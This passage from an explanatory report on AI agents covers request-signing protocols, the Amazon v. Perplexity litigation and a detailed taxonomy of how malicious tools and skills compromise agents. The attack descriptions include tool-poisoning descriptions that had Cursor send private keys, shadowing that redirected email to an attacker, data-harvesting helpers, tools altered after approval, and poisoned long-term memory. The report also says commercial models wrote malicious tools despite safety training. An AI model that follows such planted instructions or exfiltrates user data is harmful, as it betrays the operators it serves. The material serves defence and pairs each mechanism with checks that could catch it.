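3. When the agent requests a page, its program adds three headers. One gives the address of the directory. Another lists what the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and which key to use. The third contains the signature itself, which must cover at least the name of the site being visited and the address of the directory.
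4. The site downloads the directory over an encrypted connection, finds the right key and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later visits.
5. If the signature is valid, the site can attribute the request to the owner of that directory. It then decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

An impostor can copy a user-agent string in seconds but can't sign a request without the private key. A valid signature therefore proves that whoever signed the covered parts of the request holds the private key matching a public key published at that address.

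A signature does not show the purpose of a visit. Suppose the firm's agent comes from a provider that signs its requests. The expense website would learn which provider's agent was visiting, but not whether the firm had authorised it. If the fraudster's email then led the agent to change an employee's bank details, the signature on that request would still be valid. Meunier and Major state that the protocol does not authenticate human users or define who may act for whom. Tracing a request to a responsible person requires other records.

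The minimum signature also covers very little of the request. Someone who obtained a signed request could reuse its signature for any page on the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The provider can tie a signature to a single page, but the contents of a form, such as the amount of a claim, remain unprotected unless the provider adds a further check.

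A site also can't use signatures to keep a banned agent out, because the agent's provider can set up a new address with new keys. Meunier and Major accept this and say that the protocol is meant for honest visitors who want sites to recognise them. The protocol therefore works much better for listing agents to admit than for listing agents to block.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, has adopted it, and Meunier and Major published the group's first version on 1 September 2026. Like all IETF drafts, it expires after six months, on 5 March 2027, unless someone updates or replaces it. The underlying method for signing web requests is already a published specification, so companies can use the scheme before the IETF finishes its work. Several bot-detection companies check such signatures,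 but at the end of 2025 ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the index that signed its requests.

### Would signatures create new gatekeepers?

Once sites can verify agents, the easiest policy is to admit a short list of well-known agents and refuse all others. A new developer, or a firm that runs an open-source agent on its own computer, would need the approval of whoever keeps the list. Most site owners have no time to keep one, so the companies that already filter their traffic would do it for them. Some of these companies have interests of their own. Cloudflare, for example, runs a directory of verified bots and also offers sites a way to charge crawlers for each page.

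The reply is that the protocol itself gives nobody this power. Anyone with a web address can publish a key without registering, and any site can check a signature without help. Meunier and Major required that the protocol work without any earlier relationship between an agent and a site. They also point out that the existing methods are harder for small developers, because a dedicated block of network addresses is expensive and an agent can't arrange a separate password with every site on the web.

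This answers the worry about the protocol but not the one about the lists. Meunier and Major deliberately left out how an agent earns a site's trust, so a small developer's valid signature may let a site recognize the developer without giving it any reason to trust them. The filtering business also looks concentrated. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) found 119 sites that challenged or refused at least one of its two test programs, and one filtering service accounted for 61 of them. If a service of that size admitted only agents on its own list, an open protocol would be of little use to everyone else.

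### What happens to agents that announce themselves

An agent's provider has little reason to sign requests, or even to use an accurate user-agent string, if doing so gets the agent blocked. The evidence suggests this but is incomplete.

On 30 September 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried to open the home pages of 555 businesses that two payment companies had publicly named as clients. They used a simple page fetcher and an automated browser, both of which named the research project in the user-agent string. Neither program signed its requests or tried to get past a barrier. Both programs could read about 70% of the home pages, and neither could read 105 of them (19%). The share that neither could read ranged from 8% for sports and venue sites to 43% for the 35 travel sites.

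The researchers also examined four large companies in more detail. On their sales pages, three of them refused the programs that announced themselves but let in an AI assistant that was using a person's normal browser, with the person present and approving each step.

This doesn't show that the announcement was the cause. The assistant's visits differed in other ways, and the researchers never sent out the same programs without their labels. The sites might have refused any automated visitor, and some might have admitted an agent with a verified signature.

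Wang and colleagues switched on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan and sent their seven agents to the site. Six completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in its own directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Manus was probably blocked because it had identified itself. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but their agents, Claude for Chrome and Comet, kept working in the user's browser.

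Site owners have reasons to block agents. Page requests prompted by people's questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025, and an agent that reads a page doesn't look at the advertisements that fund it. By the autumn of 2026, Cloudflare's default setting for newly added domains blocked visitors it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements. Such a default applies to every new customer who never looks at the setting, including those who would welcome business from agents.

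Some sites seem to shut out agents that the site owners meant to admit. In the survey of 555 sites, robots.txt excluded the test programs at only four, so most of the refusals came from filtering systems at sites whose published rules did not forbid the visit. Twelve sites had published llms.txt, a file that presents a site's content to language models, but neither test program could read their home pages. The owners may have had a reason for this, but it seems more likely that nobody compared the two settings.

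Filters can also hide a site's rules. Sixty-three of the sites refused the request for robots.txt. Under the standard, a visitor may treat a refused file as if it did not exist and continue. But if a server or network fault makes the file unreachable, the visitor must treat the whole site as off limits. A brief fault can therefore exclude exactly the agents that follow the rules. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 330 online shops on 7 October and again the next day, access to the product page had changed at 13 of them, most often because robots.txt was unreachable on one day and readable on the other.

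A mistaken block can also continue to affect a site after it has been lifted. Chen and colleagues set up pages that returned an error, such as the one for a refused visitor, and then repaired them. xAI's fetcher soon detected when a refusal had been lifted. OpenAI's made no new request for about 25 minutes, and even after it had fetched the repaired page, 70% of the answers still reported the error. Anthropic's did not try again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. A site that blocks Claude by accident could therefore be missing from its answers for the rest of the working day, even if the owner corrects the setting within minutes.

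## May a service refuse an agent that acts for its user?

When a technical block fails to keep an agent out, a website's owner may turn to the law. In the United States, the two kinds of law that matter most are anti-hacking statutes, which forbid entering a computer system without authorisation, and contract law, which lets the owner enforce the terms of service that customers accept when they open an account.

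The leading case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about an agent that shops on Amazon with the customer's permission but against Amazon's wishes. In August 2026, a federal appeals court decided that Amazon probably couldn't use the anti-hacking statutes to stop the agent. But the ruling didn't give agents a right to use the site, and Amazon can still block them or forbid them in its terms.

### How the dispute began

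Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can find and buy goods through a customer's own Amazon account. An earlier Perplexity service used Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October 2025 that using Perplexity's accounts could make it hard for customers to return goods. According to the letter, Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

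In August 2025 Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet assistant operating in customers' accounts. In its letter, Amazon said that it had blocked the assistant and that Perplexity got round the block within 24 hours. It also demanded that the assistant identify itself. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a distinctive user-agent string, which Amazon could have used to recognise and block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. It accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and of breaking two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian statute, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity called this "bullying", according to Insurance Journal (2025), and said that Comet kept users' login details on their own devices.

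On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. A central question was whether the user's consent was enough or Amazon's terms prevailed, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Chesney sided with Amazon, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, put the order on hold during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

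Perplexity argued that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in a brief with Mozilla and others, warning that Chesney's reading of the law would hinder competition and deter people from building useful tools. On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on how the federal statute applies to AI agents.

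### Why the court decided that the user accesses Amazon

To win under the federal statute, Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Chesney had focused on authorisation. The appeals court did not need to decide whose permission counts, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

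Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes how the assistant works.

1. The user asks the assistant to do something on Amazon, such as find a product.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

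The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person". So either the user or Perplexity must be the one accessing Amazon. The court chose the user, because the user's computer sends all the requests and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

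The court's decision to treat the user, rather than the developer, as the one accessing the site is easier to dispute than its finding about the tool. The user decides what to buy, but Perplexity's servers work out the steps, and the user may not be watching. The court accepted that an AI company with greater control over its agent might itself count as accessing a site, but did not say how much control that would take.

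The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The anti-hacking statute carries criminal penalties, and the judges feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI browser. They reached the same result under the Californian law, which defines access more broadly but still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

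### How the court distinguished Power Ventures

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that connected to its users' Facebook accounts with their permission. It continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable under the same federal statute. Amazon had also told Perplexity to stop.

The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the August ruling distinguished the two cases by the route the requests took. Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook, whereas Comet's requests pass through the user's computer. The court found Comet closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Comet does much more than that extension did, but neither tool's maker contacted the site from its own servers.

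The distinction is real but narrow. The judges in *Power Ventures* assumed, without examining the point at length, that the company had accessed Facebook, so they never said that the route of the requests mattered. Oddly, the distinction also means that two developers could face different legal risks for agents that do the same shopping for the same customer, because one agent runs on the customer's laptop and the other in a data centre.

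Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision and had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact (MLex, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the August ruling stands.

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling concerned a temporary order and was based on the evidence gathered so far, so the final judgment could differ. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract) and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

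Courts can enforce such terms. Ropes & Gray describes the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not unauthorised access under the anti-hacking statute. But the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

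Contract law is harder to use against Perplexity if only its users have accepted Amazon's terms. Amazon could act against those users, but they are its own customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon suspended some customers' accounts at first, then reversed course. The article also cites Ryanair's lawsuit against Booking Holdings over data taken from Ryanair's ticketing portal. The court allowed a claim that a company can be liable under the anti-hacking statute for inducing someone else's unauthorised access. To use that theory against Perplexity, however, Amazon would first have to show that its own customers had broken the law, which is the result the Ninth Circuit wanted to avoid.

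Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with what its own servers showed. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The finding that the assistant is only a tool would not answer that kind of claim, because employees are people.

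By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). If the mobile version sends requests to Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the main reason for the August ruling would not apply to it.

Amazon also continued to block agents. On 20 September it blocked Muse, an agent that Meta had launched 12 days earlier, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a pop-up telling them that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon was still able to block it.

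### The firm's position under the August ruling

The expense website in the running example could face the same dispute on a smaller scale. Whether it may refuse the firm's agent would depend on where the agent runs.

| How the agent reaches the expense website | Whose computer contacts the website | Who accesses it, on the court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source agent in the firm's office | The firm's | The firm |
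| Browser assistant like Comet's, with the model on the developer's servers | The firm's | Probably the firm |
| Agent that runs entirely in its developer's data centre | The developer's | Unsettled, possibly the developer |

Muse may belong in the last row of the table. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If that machine runs on Meta's premises, Meta has a weaker defence than Perplexity had.

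The first two rows are better news for developers than for the firm. If the user is the one accessing a website, the user may also be the one who lacks authorisation. Commenting on the ruling alongside McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring anti-hacking claims against users. The court's concern about criminalising users suggests that it would resist such claims, but it did not decide the question.

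The expense website is unlikely to sue a customer over a few receipts. It would probably close the firm's account or threaten to, and its terms may well allow that.

### The case for a presumption of access

Current law mostly lets websites decide whether to refuse an agent that acts for its user. A different rule would presume that an agent may use a service whenever its user may. This presumption would rest on three principles, each addressing a different part of the dispute.

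The delegation principle treats the agent as its user's proxy. The firm's bookkeeper may have an agent do anything the bookkeeper may do on the expense website, but the agent gets no additional rights. EFF takes a similar view of the facts and welcomed the August ruling because users operate the tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading.

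Under two-way transparency, the agent would announce that it is an agent, perhaps with a Web Bot Auth signature, and the website would publish its rules for agents and give a reason when it refused one. A site could put those rules in an agents.txt file that lists, for example, which pages an agent may use and which actions need a person. Like robots.txt, the file would not block anything by itself.

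Under proportional restriction, a website could limit an agent only as much as needed to prevent a concrete harm. For example, it could slow down an agent that sent too many requests, but it couldn't ban all agents just because one had done so.

The principles of disclosure and access depend on each other. Perplexity wanted access without disclosing its agent, while Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves but did not want a duty to admit them. A presumption of access would make it safer for agents to identify themselves, because a service could no longer refuse them just for being labelled as agents.

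The argument is weakest where it compares the agent to a human proxy. A bookkeeper might well have phoned the employee before acting on the fraudster's email. A bookkeeper also works at human speed for one employer, whereas a website that admits a popular agent may face the same mistake in thousands of accounts in one afternoon.

### The case for letting services refuse

Amazon's arguments against agents differ a good deal in strength.

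Security is the most serious reason for refusing an agent. In its petition for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue actions by agents that enter their systems. A site has to deal with the consequences when someone tricks an agent in a logged-in account. But the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns about Comet unconvincing. A general risk of manipulation is also a better reason to limit dangerous actions than to ban price comparisons.

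Shared passwords raise a related problem. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it, and asks users to confirm sensitive actions. Even if that is true, the site can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's. This matters more to a bank than to a shop, since a bank may not recover a fraudulent transfer. A separate login that limits what the agent can do would reduce the risk, but the service would have to build one.

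Amazon also says that agents serve its customers badly. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained in 2026 that they often get prices and other data wrong, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). In court, Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this evidence of harm weak and abstract. Customers can also stop using an agent if they dislike its choices.

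Agents that browse for users also put Amazon's advertising income at risk. That income was $68.6 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. Perplexity told the court that advertising was Amazon's real concern, because agents "don't have eyeballs". Amazon denied this, and said in filings quoted by Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026) that its reputation would suffer when customers missed cheaper products and faster delivery. Amazon's motive is hard to establish from outside.

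Finally, Amazon claims a right to set the terms of its own business. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said need a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app puts its own business between the restaurant and the diner, while Comet's user is already an Amazon customer with an Amazon account. Amazon also doesn't quite meet the standard it sets for rival agents, which it expects to wait until a business opts in. Its own feature for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

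Goldman sees no easy way to settle this. He argues that website operators need the power to keep out attackers but will claim more power than they need if the law lets them. If every site can turn its preferences into legal barriers, ordinary people risk breaking the law by visiting a page without first checking that they have permission.

### Testing both rules on the expense website

Suppose the expense website bans all agents. If services have a free right to refuse, the website doesn't have to explain the ban to the firm. Its owner may be worried about fraud, or may want to sell the firm its own receipt-reading feature, and the firm has no way to find out which.

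Under a presumption of access, the owner would have to name a harm to refuse an agent, and wanting to sell a rival feature would not count. The danger shown by the fraudster's email would count. The website could guard against that fraud by having a person confirm each change of bank details on a separate device, while still letting the agent fill in claims. It could also give the agent a login that can file claims but can't edit anyone's record. The firm would keep most of the benefit, and the fraud would probably fail at the confirmation step.

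For this website, the presumption gives the better result, because the firm pays for the service, the records are its own, and the dangerous action is easy to separate from the routine ones. The main drawback is cost, since a small company that never invited agents would have to build extra logins and answer complaints. A sensible law might therefore exempt small services or let them refuse agents until a standard method was cheap. It would also have to let a site block first and explain later, because there is no time for a hearing during an attack.

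The presumption works less well for sites that depend on advertising, such as newspapers, because even an agent that does nothing dangerous may lose them money. If lost advertising counts as a concrete harm, Amazon could justify almost any ban. If it doesn't, the law would in effect require some sites to serve visitors at a loss. The three principles don't settle this, so a legislature would have to, perhaps by letting sites charge agents.

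The European Union already has a similar rule for one kind of service. Its second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires banks to let licensed companies view a customer's payment account or start a payment from it if the customer agrees. The company has to identify itself to the bank. The bank may refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. The directive combines all three principles, but it covers payment accounts, not expense websites. It also relies on licensing, which ten people running an open-source agent in their office could hardly manage as a payment company does.

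## How can a third-party tool hide malicious functions?

The firm knows almost nothing about who wrote its receipt-reading skill, yet its agent follows the skill's instructions with access to the firm's mailbox and passwords. A malicious author can hide the harmful part in the skill's code, in text that only the model reads, or on a server the firm never sees. Some of these methods leave nothing suspicious in the copy that someone checks before installing it.

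Researchers classify the methods in different ways. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sorts attacks by stage, from the entry of malicious material into an agent to its spread to other agents, while Shaikh and Montaruli distinguish 25 classes of tool poisoning alone. For an operator deciding what to check, eight mechanisms cover most of the methods, and a single attack may use several of them.

### Harmful code behind a useful function

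The simplest method is to add harmful code to a program that also does its job. Suppose the receipt skill contains a script that extracts the date, the shop and the total from a photograph. A few more lines could copy the firm's saved passwords and send them to the skill's author whenever the agent runs the script. The totals would still be correct, so the bookkeeper would have no reason to suspect anything. Anyone who read the script could find the extra lines, but the agent may run it without the model ever having read it.

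*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines what malicious code in a tool can do. A tool on the operator's machine usually can't see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent passes them on. But it inherits the agent's access to files, which often include the agent's long-term memory, its reference documents and the user's passwords. The paper lists 13 malicious behaviours. Five steal or misuse information, for instance by searching for passwords and using them. Four corrupt what the agent relies on, by deleting files and records, inserting false ones or downloading further programs. The other four stop the agent from working properly, for example by encrypting its files or taking up all the computer's processing power.

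Such tools are cheap to produce. Hu and colleagues had AI coding models write 100 working tools for each behaviour. Commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote them despite their safety training, for one to three cents per tool. The researchers then inserted harmful functions into 5,727 real tools from three MCP catalogues. They ran 130 of the altered tools, and every one performed both its advertised function and the harmful one.

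Program analysis checks a program's code, or its behaviour when it runs, for signs of harm. Hu and colleagues tried six scanners on the altered tools and on 1,147 collections of unaltered code. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, caught four of the 1,300 altered tools it was given and raised no false alarms. Cisco's MCP scanner missed about 63% of the altered tools and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the unaltered collections. Counting a tool as malicious if any of the six scanners flagged it cut the misses to about 8% but raised the false alarms to about two-thirds of the unaltered collections. Two of the researchers read 200 of the flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious.

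Malicious functions are hard to detect partly because much of their code is not harmful in itself. One of the test behaviours deletes a log file and another adds a row to a database, and legitimate tools routinely do both. A scanner can detect malicious uses of such code only by comparing the code with the tool's stated purpose, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Most of the tools they collected had fewer than 100 lines of code, so a programmer could read one fairly quickly, but that doesn't help a firm without a programmer.

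### Instructions that only the model reads

In tool poisoning, the malicious instructions are in the text that describes a tool to the model. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the attack and demonstrated it with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a private key and a file of passwords, copy them into a spare input field, and distract the user by explaining arithmetic. Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval box didn't show the key it was about to send.

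The receipt skill could work in much the same way, with a line telling the agent to attach the latest bank statement so that the totals can be matched. The harm occurs when the model follows the text. A poisoned MCP description can take effect even if the agent never calls the tool, because the description is already in the model's context. A tool's output arrives later and can differ each time, so nobody can find a poisoned output by reading the installed files. Anyone who saw the full text could spot most such instructions, but many agents show their users only a short version.

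Microsoft (2026) warned about poisoned MCP tools on 30 June. According to Waxell's *Poisoned MCP Tool Descriptions Leak Agent Data* (2026), Microsoft's example was an outside "invoice enrichment" service that a finance team had approved months earlier without a thorough review.

Software can search tool descriptions for wording typical of malicious instructions. The detector in *Same Name, Different Server* looks for text meant to make the model override earlier instructions, conceal something from the user, or read a password file first. It has to ignore defensive wording, such as a warning never to treat certain text as an instruction. Honest authors also write commands in capital letters to get the model to use their tools, so a forceful tone is weak evidence of malice.

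A tool's author can also split a malicious function between written instructions and code. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes skills whose instructions have the agent prepare a settings file, which a script in the same skill later loads and acts on. Neither the instructions nor the script needs to look malicious on its own, so a reviewer has to read them together.

### Interference with other tools

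A malicious tool can do harm through someone else's tools. In another experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and to a malicious tool that only added numbers. The malicious tool's description falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. Cursor then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing, worked without any calls to the malicious tool, so a user reading the log would see only calls to the trusted one. In the firm's case, a remark in the receipt skill that all reimbursements go through a clearing account could redirect a payment.

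Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Les Dissonances*, studied a less conspicuous version, in which the malicious tool contains no strange instructions and is presented as an aid to another tool. For example, a genuine financial news tool requires a company's stock symbol, so the researchers wrote a helper that converts company names to symbols. An earlier version of the paper (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) reports that agents tended to use the helper even when the model could supply the symbol without it.

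Once the agent uses the helper, the helper's author can collect the data the agent passes to it, which the researchers call harvesting, or make it return false data, which they call polluting. In one test, the helper changed Netflix's stock symbol to Nike's, so an agent trading shares could have acted on the wrong company's price.

To measure how many tools are vulnerable to this, the researchers used a program called Chord to test 66 working tools from the catalogues of LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents.

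1. An AI model reads the description of the target tool and writes two helpers, one meant to run just before the target and one just after it.
2. Chord gives a test agent five tasks that need the target, and records whether the agent also uses the helper in the intended position. If this happens in fewer than three tasks, Chord can rewrite the helper's description and try again.
3. Chord adds an input field to the helper that asks for data from the task, and checks whether the agent fills it in.
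4. Chord has the helper return false data, and checks whether this corrupts what goes into the target or what comes out of it.

The agent used a helper as intended at least once for 50 of the 66 tools. Helpers collected data connected with 48 of the tools and corrupted the data of 45. The researchers confirmed these results by hand.

The 50 tools are potential targets and are not malicious themselves. The result shows how exposed they would be if the operator had already installed a malicious helper, but it does not measure how often operators do so. A tool counted as affected if one of five attempts succeeded, although for the affected LangChain tools the median success rate was 100% for helpers that ran before the target and 60% for those that ran after it.

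The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It was the strongest of the three models Li and colleagues compared, and it used the helpers most often. The weakest, Llama 4 Scout, often failed to call the tools in the right order. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect more capable models to be safer from this attack.

Filters against prompt injection made no clear difference in a smaller test on ten tools, because the helper's answers looked like the data the task called for. An operator would be more likely to notice the attack by checking what the helper asks for. One test tool offered to check the format of a location but had an input field that also requested the user's current address. Similarly, the firm might ask why a tool that checks the currency on a receipt needs an employee's bank details.

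The risk grows with the number of tools that share a model. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports that, in tests, attacks from one hostile MCP server succeeded 48% of the time when it was the only server and 78% when there were five.

### Tools that change after someone has checked them

A tool may be harmless when the firm approves it and become harmful later. The bookkeeper might read the receipt skill carefully in March, and its author might add a harmful line in April. If the agent installs updates automatically, it will start using the new version without anyone approving the change. The operator of a remote MCP server doesn't have to publish an update, because the server can return a different tool description the next time the client requests its list of tools.

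A long clean record is weak evidence that a tool is safe. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an email tool called postmark-mcp had fifteen clean releases before its author added a line that secretly copied every email to an attacker.

Operators can protect themselves by pinning a tool, which means accepting only the version they approved. The agent's program computes a short code, called a hash, from the approved files and descriptions. If anything in them changes, the hash changes too, and the program blocks the tool until a person approves the new version. Pinning reliably detects changes to whatever the hash covers, but not malicious functions that were already in the approved version.

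The harmful part can also be outside those files. The receipt skill might tell the agent to read the latest formatting rules on the author's website before it processes a receipt. The author could keep that page harmless until the skill was popular and then add malicious instructions. The skill's files would stay the same, so their hash would still match.

Li and colleagues built a tool that, when it started, replaced its harmless description with one from the author's server. A reviewer could see that the tool contacts an outside address but couldn't know what the server would return next month. Only checking the text when it arrives would reveal a malicious instruction. Banning all requests to outside addresses would also break legitimate tools that look up current exchange rates or documentation.

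Sometimes the installed tool contains almost no code because the work happens on the author's server. The receipt skill could upload each photograph and receive the total in return, which is a normal design. But the author could also keep a copy of every receipt or occasionally alter a total, and the firm could not inspect the server code that did it. One of the test tools in *Les Dissonances* prepared search terms for YouTube, and its server substituted damaging terms only when the user searched for a particular election candidate. Someone who tried the tool with other searches would have seen it work correctly.

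The firm could catch altered totals by comparing some of them with the photographs. It couldn't detect that the author had kept copies of the receipts, because copying them on the server leaves no trace at the firm. Its only protection would be to send less data, for example by removing names and card numbers from the photographs.

### Look-alike names and other routes to users

These methods work only once the malicious tool, or something it depends on, reaches an operator's machine. One way to get it there is typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a tool under almost the same name as a well-known one, perhaps with a letter missing, and waits for people to install it by mistake. Operators can avoid this by checking the publisher and web address against the original project's before installing, but that is harder when dozens of legitimate tools have similar names.

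Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 guides to installing MCP servers and identified four routes by which malicious servers reach users.

| Route | Share | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike names | 34% | The user installs a server with nearly the right name |
| Compromised components | 28% | An attacker tampers with software that a popular server depends on |
| Misleading instructions | 23% | A tutorial sends the user to a malicious copy |
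| Poisoned marketplaces | 15% | A store for programming tools lists a malicious server after little vetting |

Maloyan and Namiot don't explain how they chose the guides or assigned the shares. The guides also aren't records of attacks, so the percentages can't show how often attackers use each route. Another figure is easier to interpret: 73% of the guides tell the reader to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking whether anyone has altered it. Anyone who follows such a guide gets whatever is at that address that day.

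### Harm that remains after the tool is gone

Deleting the receipt skill might not end the problem, because a script may have set another program to start automatically on the computer, as ordinary malware can. Guo and colleagues include this among the 15 behaviours in their classification of malicious skills.

A malicious tool can also hide instructions in an agent's long-term memory, the notes that many agents keep and consult in later sessions. The receipt skill could write there that a certain employee's expense claims need no approval. Weeks later, the agent might retrieve the note and act on it as if it had come from the firm. By then the skill may be gone, and the log for that day would show only that the agent had consulted its own memory.

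In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) call this memory poisoning and recommend controlling who can write to the memory and checking what the agent retrieves from it. Recording which tool wrote each note would also help, because the firm could then delete everything the skill left behind.

### Why agents make an old problem worse

Programmers build software from components that strangers wrote, and attackers have long hidden malicious code in those components. The people and components behind a program make up its software supply chain. Many attacks on agents come directly from older supply-chain attacks. Guo and colleagues found the same few lines of code, which give an attacker remote control of a computer, in a package for the programming language Python and, with only the attacker's address changed, in a skill that posed as a calculator.

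Weak vetting is also a known problem. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. The study found that vetting was weak and that developers could change what a skill did on their own servers after Amazon had approved it.

In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance which component does what. An agent's model chooses tools during the task, so a tool's developer can influence when the tool runs by wording its description well. The helpers in *Les Dissonances* depended on such descriptions to get selected.

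A malicious tool also needs less access of its own than ordinary malware does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a tool with no access to files or email can get the model to use trusted tools that do. Confining each tool to its own part of the computer therefore isn't enough, because data can still pass between tools through the model. Ordinary malware often has to exploit a flaw in the computer's defences, but a malicious tool may not need one, since the agent runs it as part of its normal work.

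Finally, a tool's author can present theft as a step in the task. Guo and colleagues describe a skill for Google's office software whose "Prerequisites" section told the agent to download and run a program from an outside address. A phishing email that tells an employee to install an urgent update uses the same trick. But an employee might wonder why reading a receipt required a new program, whereas an agent may treat installing it as routine preparation.

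Skills have one advantage over ordinary software because their instructions are in plain language. The firm's bookkeeper could read them and notice a request for bank details, even if unable to read the scripts.

### Which check could catch each mechanism?

| Mechanism | When the harm happens | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code behind a useful function | Each time the agent runs the code | Compare the code with the tool's stated purpose |
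| Instructions in a description or output | When the model follows the text | Read the full description, and inspect outputs as they arrive |
| Interference with other tools | When the agent uses another tool or passes data between tools | Inspect every value in each call, and restrict which tools may receive which data |
| Change after approval | After the author changes the tool | Compare hashes, and require a new approval if they differ |
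| Instructions fetched at run time | When the agent follows the fetched text | Restrict outside addresses, and inspect the text as it arrives |
| Code on the author's server | When the server receives data or returns a result | Limit what the agent sends, and compare results with the originals |
| Look-alike name | From installation onwards | Compare the publisher and address with the original project's |
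| Persistence across sessions | Possibly weeks later, even after the tool is gone | Review the agent's memory and the computer's start-up programs |

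## How common are malicious tools, and what have they done?
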